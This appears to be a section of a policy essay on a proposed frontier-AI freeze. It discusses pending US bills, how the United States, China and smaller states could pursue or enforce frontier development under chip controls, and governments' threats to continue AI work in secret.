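None of the American bills is close to becoming law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee after the midterms. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it when the Democrats take control, but Trump could veto it.

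### The United States, China and smaller states

The United States could move the work into government more easily than any other country. The largest clusters and most experienced teams are there, and a law that restricts only companies would leave its agencies free to use them. The main obstacle is getting Congress to pay for it. If the law also capped chips, Congress and the courts could help enforce it, although secrecy would make that harder.

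A restriction on companies would mean less in China, because the state could take over their teams. Chips are the constraint, since matching the frozen frontier would take about a quarter of the country's September 2026 computing capacity for six months. The state would have to interrupt many companies' services to free that capacity. If China's capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, this would be much easier after a year or two of a freeze. A treaty that tracked only Nvidia's exports would miss the chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms design, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

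In theory, smaller states would benefit most from a frozen frontier. If G42 in Abu Dhabi put all the chips it may import into one cluster, a nine-month training run would be about a fifth the size of the frozen frontier. A run on JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, would reach about a seventeenth. But these states depend on American chips. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips, and the Sanders–Casar bill would also use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. A small state could still secretly train an open-weight model further, but it couldn't build a gigawatt cluster without a supplier knowing.

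### Real ability and bargaining threats

To get better terms in a negotiation, a government might also threaten to continue AI development in secret. The threat is easy to make, and it can work even if the government has no program, as long as its rival believes it. That belief could also lead the rival to start its own program.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Dario Amodei took a similar position on slowing down in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They were speaking for companies, which can't commit a government, but their statements show that some of the resistance to a pause depends on whether others would also stop.

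The ability to build frontier AI takes years to develop and leaves evidence, such as a large chip order. The United States has most of the ingredients but isn't publicly known to have combined them into a program, so for now a threat to build frontier AI itself would depend on its power to take over companies' clusters. China could make a similar threat, though with fewer chips. A smaller state's threat to reach the frontier alone would be hard to believe while its chips came from abroad.
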